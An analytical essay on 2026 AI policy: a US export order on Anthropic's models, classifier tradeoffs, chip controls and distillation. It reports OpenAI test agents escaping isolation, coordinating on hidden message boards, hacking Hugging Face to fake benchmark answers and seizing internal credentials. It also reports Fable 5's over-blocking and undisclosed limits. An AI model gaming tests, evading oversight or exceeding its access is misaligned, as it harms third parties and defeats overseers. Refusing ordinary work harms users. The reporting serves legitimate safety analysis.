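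A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Export law has long treated telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as an export, and for that reason it once applied to conference talks on encryption. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the new order went further by covering the mere use of a model. A foreign user who asks Fable 5 to fix a program doesn't receive the model or learn how Anthropic built it.

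Nationality was also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. Read literally, the order shut out AISI, which had just helped to test the safeguards, and any foreign safety researchers at Anthropic. An American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to distinguish its users by nationality.

The reaction was mostly hostile. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and noted that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected it to push Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon will eventually be believed. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) includes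 all three comments.

Girnus's point is worrying for safety, because developers have a reason to warn less if frank warnings about a model make a government more likely to ban it. The order may also discourage testers from reporting jailbreaks, since one report was enough to take a product away from everyone. I have seen no evidence of either effect, and Anthropic at least responded by inviting more reports through a new programme for researchers who find ways round Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

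### What the order changed

The order is a useful natural experiment because it applied to one company while competitors kept selling similar models. It led to a specific piece of safety work, a new classifier that Anthropic trained against the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

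How much this improved safety depends on what the technique could do. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could also write the single demonstration of an attack.

If that is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could get from a Chinese model, and the new classifier prevented very little harm. Anthropic called the blocked behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work". If Anthropic's description is accurate, the extra false alarms hindered users and gave them almost nothing in return. The classifier's main benefit was that it made the government willing to lift the order.

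The finding warrants caution. Repeating a result is easier than producing it first, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its post how much the weaker models were told. The finding also doesn't show what a skilled attacker could have done with the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic chose the tests and had a lot of money at stake. The statement that CAISI's researchers consider the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" also comes from Anthropic. The government has published little of its own evidence, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the two sides had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

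Other changes were broader but are harder to credit to the order. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Some of these commitments extended work begun nearly two years earlier, and others would probably have followed from the executive order anyway.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The technique that led to the ban should score low on the first measure if weaker models really could do the same. An agreed scale would help governments as much as companies, since the Commerce Department had no accepted standard for deciding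 when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

Anthropic accepted a role for government. Around the time of the order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a legal power to block unsafe ones. That power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI research that speeds up those dangers, with protection against political favouritism or arbitrary decisions. The June order had no such protection, and it came from an administration already in a bitter dispute with the company. It is hard to tell from outside whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way.

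Eighteen days is also too short to show much about the race. GLM-5.2 appeared while officials were still debating how to release Fable 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), but Z.ai must have trained it well before the ban. Ball suggested that some people who fear AI might welcome the order because it could slow development, but there is no sign that it did.

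### Illustrative example: harmless users blocked for each attacker stopped

A classifier can be very accurate and still block far more honest people than attackers, because attackers are so rare. Let *b* be the share of users who are attackers, *d* the share of attackers the classifier stops, and *f* the share of harmless users it blocks. The number of harmless users blocked for each attacker stopped is

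*f*(1 − *b*) / (*db*).

Anthropic said that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 were an attacker, 100 million users would include 1,000 attackers. A looser classifier might stop 90% of them and block 1% of harmless users, while a stricter one might stop 99% but block 2%. These rates are invented, since Anthropic has not published the real ones.

| Classifier | Attackers stopped | Harmless users blocked | Harmless users per attacker |
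| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 900 | about 1 million | 1,111 |
| Strict | 990 | about 2 million | 2,020 |
| Effect of switching to strict | 90 more | about 1 million more | 11,111 |

The last row is the relevant one for a decision like Anthropic's in June. The strict classifier blocks an average of about 2,000 harmless users for each attacker it stops, but stopping each additional attacker means blocking about 11,000 more harmless users.

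That could still be worthwhile. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, so a blocked user might lose five minutes. For 11,111 people, that is about 926 hours, which is much less harmful than a serious attack on a hospital. But if the attacker can get the same help from another model, those hours are lost for no benefit. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is therefore very important to judging the order.

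Averages also don't show which harmless users are blocked. Suppose the classifier examines only requests about security, and that 1 million people make such requests, including all 1,000 attackers. If it stops 99% of the attackers but blocks half the harmless users, it blocks about 505 harmless users for each attacker it stops. That is a quarter of the strict classifier's ratio, and users with no interest in security are unaffected, but most of the people it blocks are now defenders.

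Stopping over 99% of attempts is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. The developer can notice the failures and close the account, but only if it runs the model itself. AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, just by asking again.

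### What the limits cost biologists, defenders and AI researchers

Biologists probably lost the most at first. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic diverted almost all questions about biology to a weaker model, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. On 7 August an update reduced these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says users should now get help with everyday matters such as interpreting laboratory results. For about two months before the update, including the 18 days when nobody had the model, people mostly couldn't use Anthropic's best public model for ordinary questions about health or biology. The company has published no estimate of the harm to science, and I doubt anyone could make a good one, because the people affected still had other capable models.

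The size of the August improvement suggests that many of the early blocks were unnecessary. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have launched with the looser version, since by August it had had two more months to learn which questions were harmless. For a model that stays on the developer's computers, it is safer to start strict and relax later.

Defenders outside the special programmes also need to find flaws in software, but Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block this work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some safeguards for professionals who apply and qualify. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used this gap to promote GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also set up tiers of access, giving GLM-5.3 to selected security partners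 in controlled environments. That resembles Glasswing, but anybody could download the model within weeks.

Small teams do gain from such a release, because they can run the model privately, adapt it and pay much less. In AISI's tests, one run through a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. Attackers can pay these lower prices too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes deciding how openly to release each model by its demonstrated safety, and opening it further only with credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. That seems better than a fixed preference for open or closed models, though it doesn't help small firms in the months before a model qualifies.

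Some safety researchers need a model's weights because they study what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. AISI uses open-weight models for part of this work. Outsiders cannot do it on the most capable models, whatever safeguards the developers choose, because the weights of those models are not public.

In June, researchers who use a model only through its interface met another obstacle when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with limits on requests about developing frontier language models and did not tell users when these limits took effect. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said they were meant to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Within days it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the limits visible. It also told The Register that its safeguards had been too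 strict (*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

The percentage is tiny, but AI researchers presumably sent many of those requests, and hiding the limits was worse for them than openly refusing. During Fable 5's first few days, a researcher measuring how well it could do AI research might have mistaken a hidden limit for a weakness in the model and underestimated how dangerous it was.

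## Break-ins and escaped agents, July and August 2026

Anthropic and the US government limited access to Mythos and Fable because of what users might do with them. In July 2026, two failures happened inside OpenAI's own systems. AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI admitted this, a small security company began breaking into OpenAI.

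### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and use a flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions.

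The trouble began during training, two months before the break-in. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

- On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents in an internal software store, which gradually became a message board.
- In late May, agents reached the internet. An internal team noticed this and some of the messages.
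- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the message board but decided that the evaluation could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the software store down, and the security team opened an incident the next day.
- On 8 July, OpenAI finished rebuilding the store. Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board the same day.
- On 11 and 12 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
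- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It found that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company that news reports named as a victim, but Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way", according to a statement in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

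At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They counted 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

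By then the agents could produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make their answers look legitimate. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had got the answers. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others.

This was misalignment, though it doesn't seem to have been part of a long-term plan to escape human control. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

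### How outsiders reached OpenAI's code

On 23 July three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI began attacking OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude. They started at a public help forum, took over employees' accounts and reached the company's private code. This took less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they proved their access by proposing a harmless change and stopped without reading the code.

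OpenAI paid the team $6,500. It confirmed that it had fixed the flaws and cancelled the affected logins, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (2026) dates the break-in to June, but the other reports put it in July.

The Wall Street Journal's sources said the code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". Aschenbrenner thought labs had to protect research secrets of this kind, while Brundage doubted they could. Nobody has shown that the researchers could also have reached the model weights.

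The team's first attempt, with Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the team's own copy of the forum but not on OpenAI's. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly got past the remaining obstacle. When one lab releases a model that is better at hacking, every other lab needs better security, so competition to build more capable models makes security more expensive for all of them.

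OpenAI also depended on its suppliers. The makers of one component had fixed the original flaw about a year earlier, but the company behind the forum software hadn't adopted the fix. OpenAI's bug bounty programme didn't cover that software, so outsiders had less reason to look for flaws in it.

### What the labs changed, and when

Agents from labs other than OpenAI had also misbehaved. In late July Anthropic reported two incidents, one during a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 kept assuming it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Meta also said that a model had hacked real systems during testing.

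*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two main responses. The table combines that comparison with OpenAI's own account and a late-July Quartz report (2026).

| Date | Lab | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security work |
| By 29 July | OpenAI | Shut down the research model, encrypted it and stopped further research access |
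| August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training |
| By 26 August | OpenAI | Tightened isolation and internet access, expanded monitoring and set new rules for reporting incidents |
| By 2 September | Anthropic | Disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, a system for blocking escape attempts, and a default block on most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters |

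OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Neither lab stopped all its research.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule may be the most useful change. The company already used AI systems to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. These systems covered most of OpenAI's internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that went wrong. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that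 the alarm is false.

OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Some hacking tests may still need to leave out those safeguards, since they could hide dangerous abilities, but OpenAI could have monitored the agents without restricting what they attempted.

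### Whether incidents, rivals or governments moved the resources

Anthropic began moving its 150 engineers in April, about three months before it reported its incidents, so the incidents can't explain why the move began. It also announced Mythos Preview in April. The hacking ability of its own models is a more likely reason for the move, although Nolan doesn't give Anthropic's explanation.

The incident clearly affected OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026) described a slowdown by 6 August, less than three weeks after the company identified the agents as its own. But OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards both because of the incident and because of the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so it might have made some of the changes even without the incident, but later.

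Government action explains the slowdown less well, because Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, after the slowdown had begun. Other state attorneys general have asked the company to keep its documents. Fear of regulators or lawsuits may have encouraged caution earlier, particularly as both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. No official is known to have ordered either pause.

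Competitors pushed OpenAI to disclose more. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at its rival Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript of the incident. OpenAI said the same day that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, and it published its findings a month later.

Rivalry may better explain why the two companies announced their pauses than why they paused. Nolan saw them competing to show that they took safety seriously without slowing so much that customers left. Some observers credited the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, signed by employees of several labs. Both companies slowed down at around the same time, so each probably lost less ground than if it had slowed alone, but there is no public evidence that they arranged this.

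The pauses show that companies can slow down despite competition, but they also suggest that it takes a lot to prompt a pause. OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June, and the company restarted its evaluations within days of the July outage. It paused training after its agents had harmed another company.

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, even though other staff had seen it. The Oak Ridge engineers also lacked a fact that others in their project knew, but in their case the cause was secrecy. Poor communication seems enough to explain what happened at OpenAI, and there is no direct evidence that a release deadline or a competitor led the company to restart the tests.

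### Where protection from thieves also contains a model

After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network. They gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A human intruder with the same access could have read them too. A different OpenAI model then found a signing key that agents had left behind in an earlier break-in and used it to create a new administrator login.

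Several of the labs' changes, including tighter control of access to weights, would help against both thieves and escaped agents. Isolating test machines and storing fewer passwords where programs can read them make it harder for either to move through the network. Blocking outbound traffic by default goes further than a cap on outbound data, because it also makes it harder for an agent to reach somebody else's server.

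Stronger protection for employees' accounts might have stopped Hacktron but would have done little about agents that OpenAI had put inside the network. Reading the agents' chains of thought could have exposed their plans, but a human thief leaves no such record, and training a model to stop when a task is impossible wouldn't prevent anyone from stealing it.

OpenAI's repair in early July is the best evidence that security alone is not enough. The security team closed a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software store. Those steps would make sense against an outside hacker, but the agents were still working on tasks they couldn't solve, and their training had not changed. They found new flaws and were back on the internet the day the rebuilding finished.

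Better isolation might have contained the agents for longer. A lab that met RAND's highest security level would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, or at least made it much harder. The agents could still have cheated on the test, altered their activity logs and attacked other machines inside the lab. A company that relied on the test results could then misjudge what its model could do.

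A model that behaves well inside the lab can still be stolen, and a thief could train the good behaviour away. A lab that fails either to keep intruders out or to contain its agents has some reason to suspect weaknesses in the other defence, because both rely on the same networks, logins and staff. The lab still needs separate evidence that its model is well behaved.

### Did security spending replace safety work?

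Public evidence suggests that the new security work at these two labs mostly took resources from products and capability research. Anthropic's 150 engineers came from product teams. OpenAI said it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and that the changes had delayed frontier research "at significant cost". It also promised more computing power for monitoring and faster work on alignment training, including training agents to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them.

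Neither company has published enough to settle the question. OpenAI didn't say how many staff it moved or how they were split between security and alignment. An alignment researcher who spends a month investigating an incident is still doing safety work, but may have put aside a project that would have prevented a different incident. The pauses presumably freed some chips, but the companies haven't said how many went to safety research. It is also unclear how many of the engineers will stay in security once the labs are training at full speed again.

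Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses "a good first step" but thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's measures include prevention as well as detection, so the criticism is partly about whether they go far enough, which outsiders can't easily test.

The record of the agents' behaviour is also incomplete. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, but concentrated on one week of activity that had started in May. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found another message board, on a little-used German programming wiki. The researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months to AI agents, which they linked to OpenAI.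 Outsiders who count only the incidents that labs disclose will therefore probably miss some.

### Testing before release comes too late

Outside evaluators were already short of time and computing power and depended on the labs' goodwill. The people Axios interviewed after the Hugging Face attack said the tests were also becoming less useful. Many frontier models score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results no longer distinguish between them, and models increasingly cheat.

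Harder tests can be expensive. A developer asked Chris Canal's company, EquiStamp, for a more difficult version of a popular hacking test, using serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that buyers from the Russian and North Korean governments push up the price. At those prices, buying 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money, but the safety test could then put other people's systems at risk.

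OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so more time before release would not have prevented the attack. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable misaligned model can already cause harm during training or internal tests. He and other evaluators want outside testing to begin earlier.

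That would give outsiders access to unfinished models, which are among the things labs most want to keep from rivals. A lab could reduce the risk by having evaluators work on its premises or through a closely monitored connection, but it would still have to trust them not to reveal models that its competitors don't know exist.

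## Chip controls, distillation and safety work in China, 2022 to December 2026

Good security can only protect a lead a lab already has. The US government also tries to lengthen the American lead over China, mainly by limiting the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent. American labs try to stop Chinese rivals from training on American models' answers. Supporters argue that these restrictions give American labs time to be careful. The restrictions could also affect how careful Chinese labs are.

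### How the chip controls grew

Export controls on chips require sellers to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips and buyers the requirement covers and how readily to approve applications. It has changed these policies several times, as notices from the law firms Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Baker McKenzie and Greenberg Traurig show.

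- In October 2022, BIS restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections, such as the H800.
- In late 2023, BIS dropped the test of connection speed, which brought those versions under control. It also began requiring licences for Chinese-owned companies in other countries.
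- In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it.
- In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began judging applications from China case by case.
- On 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences. Quartz (2026) reported that some might have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without them, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

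These rules covered who could obtain chips, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in another country's data centre. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close that gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions, and did not mention AI safety.

The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Operators already serving Chinese companies at that scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also extended its ordinary licence requirements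 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) equates the limit to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

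The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. That is roughly two months of training, and it would have taken about five months on 750 similar chips. The limit would therefore have delayed a model of that size without preventing it, but newer models are much larger. The Chinese company Z.ai's next model will have about 3 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

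### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1, its January 2025 competitor to OpenAI's o1, on H800s, which the controls allowed Nvidia to sell to China until late 2023. Many people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, but it was a better argument for closing the gap in the first rule than for abandoning limits on chips.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by counting the days since a closed model on public sale first reached the open-weight model's score. R1 was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

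Other estimates are longer. The American testing centre CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones on its own tests, for example in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Estimate | Model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1 at its release in January 2025 | 130 days |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 at its release in June 2026 | About 6 months |
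| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The choice of test explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. On a public set of school competition problems, the model scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

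All these figures leave out unreleased models, and both Chinese and American labs may have better models than the ones they have released. A lead of three to eight months is probably the most the evidence supports.

### Whether American labs spend the lead on caution

Anthropic's policy essay *2028* (2026) makes the safety argument for chip controls. It argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to skip tests before release, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so the argument needs support from somebody with less at stake.

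The main difficulty is that several competing American companies share the lead over China. Suppose a lab is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and four months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If chip controls extend its lead over the Chinese lab to 12 months, it still loses first place if it pauses for more than a month. A longer national lead gives the lab more time only if the other American labs pause too, or if the government makes them.

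So far the labs' caution has not followed the size of the lead over China. The gap was smallest around R1's release, by the estimate in *How far behind are open models?*. OpenAI added its competitor clause three months later, which fits the safety argument. But in February 2026, when the gap was wider, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back alone. The pauses of August 2026 followed security incidents, and no company said that a comfortable lead had made them possible.

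Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced in November, is the closest example of a company using the lead to slow down. Six weeks is a little under half of the 93-day gap. A company with a Chinese rival only days behind might well have decided differently, so the lead may have helped. The delay also gave OpenAI a chance to move ahead, a risk that chip controls did nothing to reduce.

### What losing rented chips could do

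Moonshot's major models have come about six months apart. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the company as saying that it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 would come in mid-2027 at the earliest, according to Cornelißen. Cornelißen also cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial in developing Kimi K3.

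Losing the chips would add about three months to the average lead if it slowed Moonshot's releases from every six months to every 12. This assumes that each new model is two months behind on the day it appears and that the gap then grows until the next one. The gap would run from two months to eight with releases every six months, averaging five, and from two months to 14 with releases every 12 months, averaging eight. The lead would grow by more if new models also came out further behind. Other Chinese labs could fill part of the gap in the meantime.

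That is well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. The forecast is also uncertain because it comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of access, while data centres may get licences or keep Chinese customers below the limit.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person told The Business Times that the chip rule could push the release into 2027, but that American labs' safeguards against distillation had already contributed to the delay. Any slowdown in Chinese AI over the next year will therefore be hard to attribute to chip controls alone.

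The rule could also help American labs go faster. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip has fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The drop may have other causes, but if departing Chinese customers explain some of it, then the rule, which was meant to make room for caution, has made computing power slightly cheaper for everyone else.

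### Domestic chips, open weights and trust

Critics of the controls say that they push China to build a chip industry the United States can't influence. Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes began years before 2022 and still haven't closed the gap. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In a statement to the US Senate, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security also said that American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones (Chhabra, 2025).

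These figures show that China is far behind, but the controls may still have affected its efforts. Huawei can be growing fast despite a falling share, because Nvidia is growing too. Chinese companies that can't rely on American supplies have a reason to buy Huawei's chips even when they are worse, and those purchases pay for better ones. The controls probably widen the gap for some years and make it harder to maintain later.

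Chip shortages also give a company a reason to publish its weights, because customers who download a model run it on their own chips. Companies have other motives too, such as attracting developers. Anthropic believes that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private. If the controls do encourage open release, they make safeguards easier to remove.

The controls' effect on trust is harder to judge. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large lead. But in Stafford and Trager's model of a bargain between a leader and a laggard, the bargain fails if the gap is too wide, so a larger lead may help only up to a point. The controls have not ended contact between American and Chinese officials, who were still holding talks in July 2026. But they make it easier for Beijing to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep the United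 States ahead.

### Distillation and the American response

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). The student picks up skills that the teacher's developer needed huge amounts of computing power to produce. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could therefore undercut the chip controls.

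On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the July talks, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it to make small models from their own large ones, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, so the dispute is mostly about permission.

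It is also unclear how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Z.ai's delay suggests that distillation matters a good deal to at least one company.

In September 2025, Anthropic had already banned companies anywhere in the world from using its models if owners based in China or another restricted region held a majority stake. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier AI company had gone that far. Ownership is easier to check than each user's nationality, and the difficulty of checking nationality was the problem with the government's June 2026 order on two Claude models. But a company with 49% Chinese ownership can still buy access, and anyone willing to break the rules can use an account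 in someone else's name.

A ban by one lab also pushes distillers to other labs' models. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The ban has a drawback for safety too, because a Chinese-owned business that loses Claude will probably switch to a local model, and local models have generally had weaker safeguards.

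### Whether distilled models keep their teachers' safeguards

Much of the protection on a model like Claude is outside the model itself. When a safeguard classifier blocks a dangerous request, a company collecting answers to train its own model gets nothing useful to train on. That student model ends up with no copy of the classifier and few examples of refusals, and its developer may discard the refusals it does collect.

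*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tested what does carry over by comparing models distilled from a reasoning model with ordinary versions trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Distilled models | Ordinary versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic text after a harmless prompt | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| Stereotypes after a harmless prompt | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Leaks of private information after three examples of protecting it | 5.1% | 22.4% |
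| Leaks of private information after three examples of leaking it | 49.7% | 96.5% |

The distilled models were worse on bias but much better on privacy. They also declined to answer only about 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, although declining was often the honest response.

Distillation can also damage a student model's existing safety training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers trained safe student models on a teacher's answers to harmless tasks. The students got better at the tasks but complied with harmful requests more often. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so the effect could be larger or smaller when a company retrains a whole model.

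A developer can pass on safety through distillation by designing the training to do so, as *SafeSteer* (2026) did. Its teacher model refused almost everything, including harmless requests, yet the students learned to be safer without refusing the harmless ones. Most tests of distilled models measure only their skills, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes, so a developer could lose safety behaviour without noticing.

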